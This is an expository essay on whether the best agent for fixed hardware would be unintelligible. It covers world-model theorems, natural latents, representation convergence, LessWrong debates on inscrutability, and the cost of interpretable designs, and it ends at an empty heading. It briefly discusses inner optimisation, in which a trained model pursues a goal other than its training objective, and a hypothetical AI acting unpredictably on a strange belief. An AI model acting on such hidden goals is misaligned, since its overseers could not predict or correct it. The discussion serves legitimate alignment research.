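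Kumar and colleagues also concede that a well-organised network is not necessarily the most compressed one. The shortest description of a single picture of a skull might leave out separate controls for winking or opening the mouth, because they are useful only for drawing other faces. An agent that has to learn in many environments might benefit from such controls, but if memory is scarce, the benefit has to justify the memory they use.

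## Does limited memory force structure that people could recognise?

When memory is scarce, any design, tidy or untidy, has to be worth the memory it uses. The best argument against Wyeth's claim rests on this, because programs with no structure at all need far more memory than any machine has.

The least structured agent possible is a table that lists a response to every history of observations. Its entries need not be related to each other. If each observation is one bit, there are 2¹⁰⁰ histories of 100 observations, or about 10³⁰. A table of one-bit responses to every history of up to 25 observations would fill the chess computer's 8 megabytes of program memory. To respond well after the hundredth observation, the computer's program must reuse the same instructions and facts across many histories, because there are about 2 × 10²² histories for every bit of the program.

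So the limit that makes a program pack its memory densely also rules out programs without structure. Both can hold because the program may have no description much shorter than itself, even though a full table of its behaviour can be described in some 10²² times less space.

Reuse alone does not guarantee a pattern that people can find. A cryptographic generator is also a short program, and people can't find a pattern in its output. But an agent's responses have to work, so if 67 million bits produce good responses in 10³⁰ situations, they must capture regularities in the world, and people may know some of them.

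### A model of the world in the agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model is an estimate of every transition probability, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose its actions at random.

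The agent accepts goals that consist of sub-goals in a fixed order, or an either-or choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is a transition probability and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

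$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A researcher can recover the estimate by offering the agent choices that work like bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, a number the researcher does not know. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then pull the lever 100 times with at most k openings, or press a red button and then pull it 100 times with more than k openings. The researcher repeats the offer for every k from 0 to 100. The best possible agent presses red up to k = 29 and green from k = 30, because 30 is the smallest k for which "at most k openings" is the likelier outcome. The estimate is therefore 30/100.

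Each pull counts as two sub-goals, so with the button press these goals have a depth of 201. For an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.05 of the truth. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so at a depth of 20,001, it still reveals the probability to within 0.015. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 pulls, the permitted error at depth 201 would be about three times the probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about it.

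Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action need no such model. In an experiment, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as n, the depth of the goals the agents were good at, increased.

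### A model without a readable program

This procedure uses only the agent's choices, without examining its program, so it recovers the same model from a tidy agent, an obfuscated copy of that agent, and a table of the same choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning. The researcher also has to supply the list of states and actions, so the procedure cannot reveal any concepts of the agent's own. The procedure can help with prediction, because anyone who has the model can work out which actions serve a given goal, but only if there are few enough states to list.

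The theorem also covers agents that know less than the term "world model" suggests. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a related result for partly hidden environments that restart from time to time. In Cifuentes's version, every state may look the same to the agent. The best it can then do is press the right button and act at random, which eventually produces 100 pulls because the goal has no deadline. Such an agent needs the lever's probability and some arithmetic, but it does not need to know where the lever is.

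An agent with limited memory will also know some parts of its world better than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that act only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time. Where the agent does well on goals that depend on a transition, its choices determine an accurate estimate of that transition. For other transitions, any model built from its choices must differ noticeably from the real environment.

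Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an agent must know to pursue a single goal. They assume that every environment with n states and m actions is equally likely, and prove that the best policy for any reward that varies between states carries exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. They make no claim about the form this information takes inside an agent, and a table of 20 actions, one for each state, is enough to hold all of it.

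Their proof also shows that each possible table is best in an equal share of environments. So if the environment were chosen at random, the best table would be random too, and almost certainly incompressible. Wyeth's noise claim would be right about an agent in such a world. Any structure that people could recognise in the best agent must therefore come from regularities in its environment.

### Beliefs, goals and search

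A model could be somewhere in a program without being a separate part of it. *Agent structure problem* describes a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system that behaves like an agent probably also has the structure of one. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019. It became better known when John Wentworth described his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) and offered a bounty for progress.

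The structure in question usually has three parts: beliefs about how the world works, a representation of goals, and a search that uses the beliefs to find actions that serve the goals. If the conjecture were true of the best agent on fixed hardware, a person who inspected the program would at least know what to look for.

Without a limit on program length, the conjecture fails, because for any agent with a finite lifetime there is a lookup table that behaves identically and has none of the three parts. A length limit excludes the table, but other counterexamples remain. A robot that always keeps one hand on the wall can get out of every maze without loops, even though it has no map or plan. A reader of *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* suggested a virus, which reliably steers a population towards coughing without planning anything. The reader conceded that someone could say a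 planner must have built the virus, and did not think the example ruled out the conjecture.

These counterexamples do one thing well, so a measure of intelligence that covers many tasks would exclude them. Alex Flint's proposal, in a comment on johnswentworth's post, is harder to dismiss. He claims that a counterexample can be constructed from an agent whose modelling and planning are both forms of gradient descent. Two processes that work the same way could plausibly share instructions, and merging them might even be an advantage on a machine with little memory.

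The best program may also lack a representation of its goal, since in Russell and Subramanian's definition only the designer needs one. A program can be divided into separate parts and still have parts that people can't read, such as Stockfish's neural network.

### Concepts that different agents would share

Even if agents differ in their overall design, they might divide the world into the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions for this in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a bent coin. Suppose two agents each see the results of 20,000 tosses, divided into two equal batches. The bias has two useful properties:

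- It mediates between the batches. Once an agent knows the bias, one batch gives no further information about the other.
- The batches represent it redundantly. Either batch alone is enough to work out the bias to within about one percentage point.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. Suppose the agents make the same predictions but use different latents. If one agent's latent A mediates, and the other's latent B can be worked out from either batch, then A determines B. Given A, the two batches are independent, so the values of B worked out from each batch are also independent. But these values always agree, and independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so A leaves only one possible value for B. If both latents have both properties, each determines the other.

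*Natural Latents* shows that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate another's latents. It also suggests that a system limited to passing its predictions through a narrow channel will often tend to represent a natural latent, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. This is an intuitive expectation, not a theorem about the best program.

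Many situations have no natural latent. For example, if two thermometers each give one noisy reading, the true temperature mediates between the readings, but neither reading is enough to determine the temperature. The theory also doesn't account for format. If an agent encrypts the coin's bias with a fixed key, the encrypted number and the bias determine each other, so they count as the same latent.

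Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts instead from how to store information so that each question requires reading only a small part of it. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with cases where all of the information has to be encoded. Suppose an office stores a person's name (100 bits), date of birth (15 bits) and address (60 bits). A passport form needs the name and date of birth, and a library form needs the name and address.

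| How the office stores the information | Total size | Bits to read for the passport | Bits to read for the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one compressed archive | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| A separate file for each form | 275 | 115 | 160 |
| The name in a shared file, the rest in two small files | 175 | 115 | 160 |

The last arrangement is as small as the archive and as quick to read as the separate files. Ideally, answering any set of questions requires reading no more bits than the answers contain. With two questions, the shared file in any arrangement that meets this ideal is a natural latent. Either form is enough to work out the name, and once the name is known, reading one form doesn't help predict the rest of the other. Two agents that both reached the ideal would therefore have equivalent shared files. When the questions overlap less neatly, agents can only come close to the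 ideal.

A shortage of time as well as memory weakens the argument that the best program would look like noise. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski says that compression mashes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into "discrete droplets". Both save memory, but an agent short of time would do better to store its knowledge in pieces it can retrieve separately than to decompress everything to reach one part. Each piece might still look like noise, but the boundaries between the pieces would be real divisions that people could look for.

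### Do trained networks converge?

Neural networks provide some evidence about whether different systems arrive at the same concepts. A network represents each input as a list of numbers. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one is trained on text and another on images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and their explanation was that all the networks approach the same statistical model of reality. Researchers can test the hypothesis by checking whether two networks agree about which inputs are similar. If a vision network represents photographs of a violin and a cello with similar lists, a language model should also represent their captions with similar lists.

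One proposed explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. This would matter for the most intelligent agent, which has to do well at many tasks. The explanation also fits the two skull networks, which drew only one picture and organised it very differently internally.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and says that it extends to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) as suggesting that some of the similarity may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that networks come to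 agree on how inputs relate to one another, but that the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement on the distances between inputs.

In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studies when convergence should happen in theory. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that responds to each action with an output. One example has two states. It prints 010101... while the action is "continue" and stays in its current state when the action is "stay". A four-state machine with two copies of each state can produce the same outputs, and merging the copies gives the two-state machine.

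Such merging does not always lead to a common form. Cifuentes shows that some simple behaviours have implementations so different that no merging can make them match, even approximately. Two restricted kinds of transducer always have a unique smallest form, apart from the choice of coordinates in the linear kind. In predictive transducers, the previous state, the action and the output together determine the next state. Linear transducers represent states as points in a space and update them by linear maps. Under some conditions, machines of either kind that behave almost alike also have almost the same smallest form.

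A limit on memory favours small forms, so the theorems give some support to the idea that efficient agents share structure. However, size in these theorems means the number of states or dimensions, not code length or running time, and a program might keep extra states because they save steps. A change of coordinates can also spread one quantity over many neurons, as superposition does with features. Both agents would then share a structure that is hard to see in either of them.

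### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Even if machines share concepts, people still have to be able to learn them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. The researchers developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from it and chose positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied these concepts, and all four got better at solving the positions.

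Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people lack but could understand. This is evidence that at least some of the knowledge in a very strong program is intelligible. But the study covered only concepts that its method could extract, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on concepts the method would miss. Players could also solve more positions without understanding how the network finds its moves. And nobody has shown that AlphaZero is the best chess program for its hardware.

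Chess may also be an unusually favourable case, because people have studied it for centuries and these players were among the best in the world. The guarantee that agents can translate each other's latents assumes that the agents make the same predictions, but the most intelligent agent would be valuable partly because it could predict things that people cannot.

Suppose the quality of a factory's products depends on 1,000 settings that all affect one another, and either of two large batches of products contains enough information to work out every setting. If the settings also account for everything the batches have in common, the complete list is a natural latent, like the coin's bias. Any two agents that used natural latents for the batches could in principle translate each other's versions of the list. But a person could read all 1,000 numbers and still be unable to keep them in mind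 or predict their combined effect.

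## Is it the design or the learned knowledge that resists understanding?

A program can be hard to understand because of what it knows or because of its design, meaning how it learns, stores what it has learned and chooses its actions. A list of 1,000 interacting factory settings, for example, would be hard to understand in even the tidiest program. Wyeth's 2024 claim doesn't specify which of the two would make the best agent unintelligible. Several LessWrong essays debate this question, two of them in response to a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

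### Tires in the source code

The tweet was about whether mortal humans could secure a system made of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers in matrices (large grids) against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) could not tell what alternative Yudkowsky had in mind, and asked whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would be written directly into the source code of a human-level AI.

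Byrnes argued that if an AI's source code contained facts such as "tires are usually black", it would be so long and complicated that nobody could make sense of it. Even this fact needs qualifying, because there are many kinds of tires, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, struggled with this problem for decades. If the fact is not in the source code, the code must be a learning algorithm that finds out about tires for itself. Such an algorithm might be short and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3 and its 175 billion parameters.

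Byrnes then considered several readings of the tweet, including that the problem was the use of matrices or the quantity of numbers. A diagram with 175 billion arrows between unlabelled nodes would be no better than matrices, because nobody learns anything from reading that node 484,280,985 connects to node 687,664,334 with a weight of 0.034. People might cope with only 175,000 numbers, but an average adult knows 20,000 words, which would leave fewer than nine numbers for each word and everything a person knows about the thing it refers to.

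Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky regards the inscrutable numbers as a bad decision rather than inevitable. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is difficult "using the techniques we actually have", which leaves room for better ones. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly allows that people could learn how AI systems solve problems internally, but predicts that the fastest path to more powerful systems will not teach them much about it. If that is right, today's systems are opaque partly because their developers are in a hurry. That tells us little about whether the best program for a fixed machine would be opaque, because which program is best does not depend on how long people take to find it.

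If the best program's tasks require broad knowledge, the argument about tires applies to it, but shows only that it must contain many facts, as a telephone directory does. The chess computer's 8 megabytes could hold about 350,000 plain sentences as short as "tires are usually black", and a person could look up any of them. The best program would probably pack its facts more tightly, and whether anyone could still look them up would depend on how it packed them.

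### A short start that grows complicated

Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* starts from the same tweet. He guesses Yudkowsky's alternative would be a clean program with careful comments explaining its prior (what it believes before seeing any data) and its decision rules. Like Byrnes, Wyeth thinks the starting algorithm can be fairly short. But Byrnes expects complexity because the world is complicated, while Wyeth expects it because algorithms tend to become complicated as they approach the limit of what is possible.

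Wyeth's fourth reason, after Legg's theorem, Blum's theorem and the noise-like look of maximally compressed objects, is the evidence from deep learning, which he calls "more of an intuitive argument". He recalls that Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, called large trained networks "cursed" in a talk. Wyeth notes that his more rigorous reasons seem to apply less widely, so he does not consider the question settled.

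Wyeth also asks whether an elegant starting algorithm would make an AI safer. He argues that if the algorithm rewrites itself until it looks like noise, the benefit of starting with a short one is unclear. He thinks safety depends on what the system optimises, so a complicated algorithm may be about as safe as a simple one that optimises the same thing.

A short algorithm may not make it easier to determine what the system optimises. A language model is first trained to minimise its log loss on the next token, but the trained model may contain a process that pursues some other goal, a problem known as inner optimisation. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence have this problem too. He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to help, because people could then remove unnecessary complications and choose the system's goal more wisely.

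A reader of the essay added that understanding a design can rule out particular failures. For example, a designer could put tight bounds on an agent's probabilities to prevent it from giving up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. But the reader remarked that being well understood often just means "you know how the AI will kill you", and a safe system has to avoid every serious failure.

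### A billion concepts in a known format

One reply to Byrnes describes an option between writing facts by hand and accepting whatever training produces. A learning algorithm could store what it learns as concepts in a known format, each with a known job done in a known way. People wouldn't have written any of these concepts, and there might be a billion of them, but people would know how to read each one. Another reply sketches a whole agent of this kind. One module turns sense data into beliefs, another uses the beliefs to choose actions, and a utility function scores the results. People could prove theorems about how the modules work together.

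Wentworth argues that a known format explains less than it appears to. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) takes a standard example of a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make this graph look easy to read, but the mathematics does not use them, so a program would behave the same way if someone replaced them with random strings. The same graph could also show how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

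Wentworth takes interpretability to mean working out which things in the world a model's internal quantities correspond to. Labeling a node "tree" does not solve that problem, because someone still has to check that the node responds to trees. He suggests that neural networks at least make our ignorance obvious, whereas a familiar label can make people think they understand a node when they do not.

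Even without labels, though, the graph contains useful information. If A is the season, B and C are rain and the sprinkler, D is the wet pavement and E is slipperiness, the probability of any combination is

$$P(A,B,C,D,E) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A)\,P(D \mid B,C)\,P(E \mid D)$$

Here P(B | A), for example, is the probability of B given A. If every quantity has two possible values, the graph needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers, while a table of all the combinations needs 31. A reader who didn't know what the letters stood for could still see from the graph that A can affect E only through D. Wentworth accepts that the graph provides some information of this kind, but he does not count it as interpretability.

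A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that its title is too strong. A graph that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000, but if the graph needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people will probably understand neither. The comparison therefore depends on how large the graph would have to be to do what the network does.

A fair comparison also requires both systems to learn from data. One reply to Wentworth points out that a logical or probabilistic model cannot do everything deep learning does if a person has to write its whole structure by hand. Another accepts that learned models of the two kinds differ mostly in degree, and says it is unclear whether the difference is large. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* had already questioned both parts of the usual claim that linear models are interpretable and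 deep networks are not.

Some systems that learn small programs from data remain readable, including one that recognises handwritten characters. Their designers allow only programs built from parts that people understand. Nobody knows whether this restriction would still work for a model of the whole world, which would have to cover everything from tires to etiquette to tricks for solving math problems.

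### Is the subject matter to blame?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that networks are hard to read mainly because of what they learn. Image networks learn to detect lines and curves, then combine these to detect eyes and faces. Language can describe anything that exists and things that never could, so a model trained on all human text has to represent far more than an image network does. 1a3orn expects any model that predicts text as well as the best networks to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its components.

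The essay also argues that intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, uniform, connected units, and that matrices are the most readable version of them. Brains work this way too, but their neurons fire at different times, which makes them harder to follow. In an artificial brain with physical synapses, even reading the strength of a connection could be a major task, whereas anyone can copy the weights of a digital network from a file.

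1a3orn's evidence that intelligence requires such units comes from history. Animals became intelligent by growing larger brains or packing neurons more tightly, and fairly simple networks beat programs that engineers had spent years writing for translation or image recognition. 1a3orn admits that this is not proof. In the discussion, a critic conceded that networks do better, but only in "blind development", where nobody knows in advance which methods will work. The reply was that intelligence is basically entering an unfamiliar domain and adapting to it.

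That reply is reasonable for an agent that has to learn in many environments, but the history is weak evidence about the best program. Evolution and engineers both found networks through gradual improvement. Neither could search every program a machine can run, so the best program might be one that gradual improvement would not reach.

1a3orn also denies that anything is inherently inscrutable. Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion using Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, which an astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of understanding. The comparison is encouraging only if the knowledge in a network has a similarly simple explanation. Six numbers specify a planet's orbit around the Sun, but no short law is likely to explain the colours of tires, the spelling of English and the rules of etiquette.

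### Restricting how people build the program

Another reply to Byrnes starts from the word "secure". Engineers who want a complex system to be secure usually restrict how they build it, because securing an arbitrarily built system afterwards is much harder. Programmers can fairly easily prove that software is secure if they write it in a suitable formal language, but they may struggle to prove anything important about an unknown program downloaded as machine code. On this view, the trouble with GPT-3's parameters is that the training method placed no useful restrictions on what they could compute.

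The Collatz conjecture remains unproven after decades of work, and the reply warns that similar calculations could easily turn up inside a program that nobody designed. It therefore recommends developing methods that never produce them.

Another reader objected that mathematicians have proved a good deal about the Collatz rule. They have shown, for example, that for every sufficiently large n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers up to n eventually reach 1. This is much weaker than the conjecture, since it guarantees only about one number in 10¹⁶ when n is 10¹⁰⁰. A third reader pointed out that computers have confirmed the conjecture for all starting numbers up to 2⁷¹, which covers every number that fits in 64 bits. That helps on real hardware, but tripling a large 64-bit number can give a result that no longer fits, and the program may then do something the conjecture does not cover.

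Like Antihydra, a program that follows such a rule can be easy to read and still hard to secure. Conversely, a restriction might guarantee that a program stops on time, or that it never sends a certain message, but leave the rest of the program no easier to understand.

Restrictions can also exclude the best program. If 𝓡 is the set of programs that a safe building method can produce, and 𝓛_M is the set of all programs that the machine can run, then

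$$\max_{l \in \mathcal{R}} V(l) \;\leq\; \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l)$$

where V is the score. The two sides are equal only if at least one of the best programs satisfies the restrictions. In the busy beaver contest, a ban on Collatz-like rules would exclude most of the strong contenders. People who favour restricted construction can therefore accept Wyeth's claim about the best agent and choose to build a different one.

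### Readable values, unreadable world model

Some replies to Byrnes propose making only the agent's goals readable. One starts from AIXI, whose definition separates predictions about the world from the value of what happens. A very intelligent agent will know things that people do not, so its model of the world will be partly opaque to them, but its values could still be simple. The hope is that researchers will find a similar division inside trained networks, remove the values training produced and insert readable ones.

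Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky's early plans for safe AI also allowed the finished system to be inscrutable, as long as its designers had written its goals by hand and correctly proved that it would keep them as it improved itself.

Wyeth's remark that a separate module for goals might require a somewhat larger computer applies to this proposal. An agent with separate modules predicts an outcome and then passes the prediction to the goal module for a score. A program that combined prediction and scoring could skip any prediction that never affected the score, or store the right action for common situations. If the separation took up 80 kilobytes, the 8-megabyte chess computer would need about 1% more memory.

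So the proposal is compatible with Wyeth's claim. The best program might have no separate goals, while one almost as good might have a goal module that people could read. But they may not learn much from reading it. In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, rewards arrive through the input channel, so the whole module could be one line that adds them up. Anyone could read that line and still not know what the agent would do to get its rewards.

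If the goal concerns the world itself, the module has to refer to something in the world model. Suppose people want an agent to keep tires in good condition, and its module is set to maximise quantity 48,213. The instruction is clear, but its meaning depends on what quantity 48,213 represents, and that is in the opaque world model. The agent may have no concept that matches "tires in good condition", or its concept may differ slightly from the human one and lead to bad results when the agent pursues it as far as it can. A reader who works on AIXI called this part of the problem very hard, because AIXI can express its beliefs as arbitrary programs.

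A strange world model can also make an AI with harmless goals act strangely. In one reader's example, an AI that wants paperclips comes to believe that it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it takes a particular action. Its values are unchanged and perfectly readable, but nobody could predict its behaviour without knowing about that belief.

Readable values therefore require at least some readable concepts in the world model. Wyeth's somewhat larger computer would have room to keep the goals separate from the rest of the agent. It might not have room for a world model whose concepts match ours, and he did not estimate the computing resources that would require.

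### Judgements that do not fit into words

An agent can have readable goals and still make judgements that nobody can explain. AlphaGo, a program that defeated top players of the board game Go, combined a readable search with neural networks, as Stockfish does. The networks' judgement that a position is promising draws on experience from a huge number of games, which no short argument can reproduce.

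AlphaGo could be made to justify such a judgement by choosing a few lines of play that happen to agree with it. These lines might convince a spectator, but they would not be the reason for the judgement. If the spectator found a mistake in one of them, the network's evaluation of the position would stay the same. People do something similar when they reach a conclusion by intuition and then think of arguments for it.

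Requiring a full explanation for every move could also make the player weaker. A Go master who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would lose more games, and AlphaGo would play worse if it shifted much of its computing time from its networks to search. Both examples fit Wyeth's claim, although neither concerns the best possible player.

People can still learn when to trust a judgement they can't follow. Someone who advises against a plan because of a bad feeling might say that the feeling comes from meeting a hundred people in similar situations, and that such feelings have been right more than half the time. For a network, the equivalent would be a description of its training data and its record on similar cases. This helps people decide whether to rely on the network, but it does not make the network legible, because it does not explain how any part of it works.

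### Disagreements of fact and of wording

Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they want to understand. The LessWrong writer Kaarel, quoted in a reader's comment on Wyeth's essay, compares an AI to life in a simulated universe. Someone could know the universe's initial state and all its laws without understanding the creatures that evolve there. Likewise, someone can understand the code that trains an AI without understanding the AI. Byrnes is right that the algorithm behind GPT-3 was readable, and Yudkowsky can still call GPT-3 inscrutable because he means the trained model.

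1a3orn and Wyeth also disagree less than their language suggests. The claim that everything can be understood means that every fact about a network can be explained in principle. A network could still be unintelligible in practice, and 1a3orn accepts that interpreting networks will take an enormous amount of work.

Kaarel then makes a factual claim about systems with a fixed, understandable structure that learning only fills with content, the kind the known-format proposal recommends. Kaarel argues that any such system will either need more computing power than could fit in our galaxy to achieve anything impressive, or work in a way that people do not understand even though they know its structure. The passage gives no proof, but the mixed designs of Stockfish and AlphaGo partly support the claim.

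Cyc and the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules were mostly written by hand, lost to systems with large numbers of learned parameters. Their failure shows mainly that hand-written knowledge is not enough. It does not show how well a program would do if it learned as much as a network does but had to store everything in a format that people could read.

The answer may depend on how much the facts interact. If most of what an agent knows is like the colour of tires, people who know the format could look up the few facts behind a decision and predict what the agent will do. But if most of its decisions depend on thousands of facts at once, as with the factory settings, people could read every entry and still fail to predict the result.

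## How much capability does a legible system give up?

If the best program for a machine is unintelligible, people might still settle for a legible one that does almost as well. They could measure what they would give up by running both programs on the same machine and comparing scores, or by finding how much more hardware the legible program needs to reach the same score. The first measure is more relevant to Wyeth's claim, which fixes the hardware. Under the second, a legible program would still count as asymptotically bounded optimal if the extra hardware it needed stayed within a constant factor.

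Most measurements, like the Elo gap between Stockfish's two evaluations, compare programs that may both fall short of the best of their kind. One exception is a measurement from a simple planning game, where researchers could calculate the best possible strategy.

### Readable rules for a planning game

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) studies a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. The tree has 12 nodes, and each hides a gain or a loss that is zero on average. Before the climb, the player can reveal any node for $1, so they have to decide which nodes are worth revealing and when to stop. This is the problem of Good's metalevel rationality, choosing which computations to do before acting.

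The researchers calculated the optimal strategy exactly, but the game has more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, and people couldn't learn much from a list of the best click in each. So they wrote a program that turns a strategy into a readable rule. It takes 64 demonstrations of the optimal strategy and looks for a short logical formula that reproduces them, built from a set of 14,206 readable conditions, such as whether a node is on the highest level among the unrevealed nodes. If no short formula reaches about 70% of the optimal score, the program drops the group of demonstrations that is hardest to describe and tries again. The researchers then translated the formulas into flowcharts.

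They tested three versions of the game, both in simulation and with people they recruited online. The figures for people are medians:

| Where the largest gains and losses are | Optimal strategy | Readable rule | People with the flowchart | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 36.80 | 33.25 |
| on the first step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.45 | 22.85 |
| the same on every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 6.20 | 4.00 |

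The readable rules lost about 2%, 6% and 25% of the optimal score. A rule based only on one step achieves nearly the optimal score when that step matters much more than the others. A short rule loses much more when every step matters equally, because the best click then depends on more of what the player already knows.

These losses can overstate the price of legibility, because the program did not always find the best readable rule. In the second version, the rule is to reveal all three nodes on the first step and then take the best path. Each of these nodes is equally likely to be worth −48, −24, 24 or 48. The best of the three is worth 48 in 37 cases out of 64, 24 in 19 cases, −24 in 7 and −48 in 1, so the expected score after paying for three clicks is

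$$\frac{37 \times 48 + 19 \times 24 - 7 \times 24 - 1 \times 48}{64} - 3 = 28.5$$

This agrees with the simulated score of 28.47. But the player has no reason to keep clicking on the first step after finding a 48. Stopping there would take only 2.3 clicks on average and raise the score to about 29.2. That rule is just as readable and removes more than 40% of the loss.

People also had trouble following the flowcharts. Among people given a flowchart, the median participant's clicks agreed with it 74% of the time in the first version, 66% in the second and 54% in the third, even though people in the third version had practised the relevant questions beforehand. The flowcharts improved scores in the first and third versions, but the difference in the second was not statistically significant.

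### When many models are equally accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that legible systems need not give up any capability for many practical predictions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past offences. In one of her examples, a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and criminal history was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used for similar predictions.

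Her explanation is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Such ties are common because measured accuracy varies by chance. If a model is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 new cases will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, so a test of that size can't reliably distinguish models that differ by one point.

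The argument is weaker when the input is raw pixels or text, which must first be turned into meaningful quantities. An agent that faces many unfamiliar environments has to do this for itself. A simple model is also less likely to tie with the best one on tasks where skill matters more than luck. In chess, a slightly better evaluation can win games as long as the opponent still makes mistakes. Even where a simple model comes within a fraction of a point of the best, the strict optimum may still be complex.

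### Removing most of a network's connections

Researchers have tried to make language models legible by limiting their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of it to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. The sparsest networks kept only about one weight in 1,000.

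To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the network must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with the rest of the network's activity held at its average, and counted the connections in that circuit. On average, the circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted code equally well.

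The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

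A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. This part of the network was legible enough for the researchers to predict a mistake. A very long list should dilute the average, and when they tested this, the complete network did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

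But this was true only of selected tasks. The researchers had chosen tasks that looked simple, and each of the three circuits they explained took about a day of work. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful to a network.

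### What the sparse networks cost

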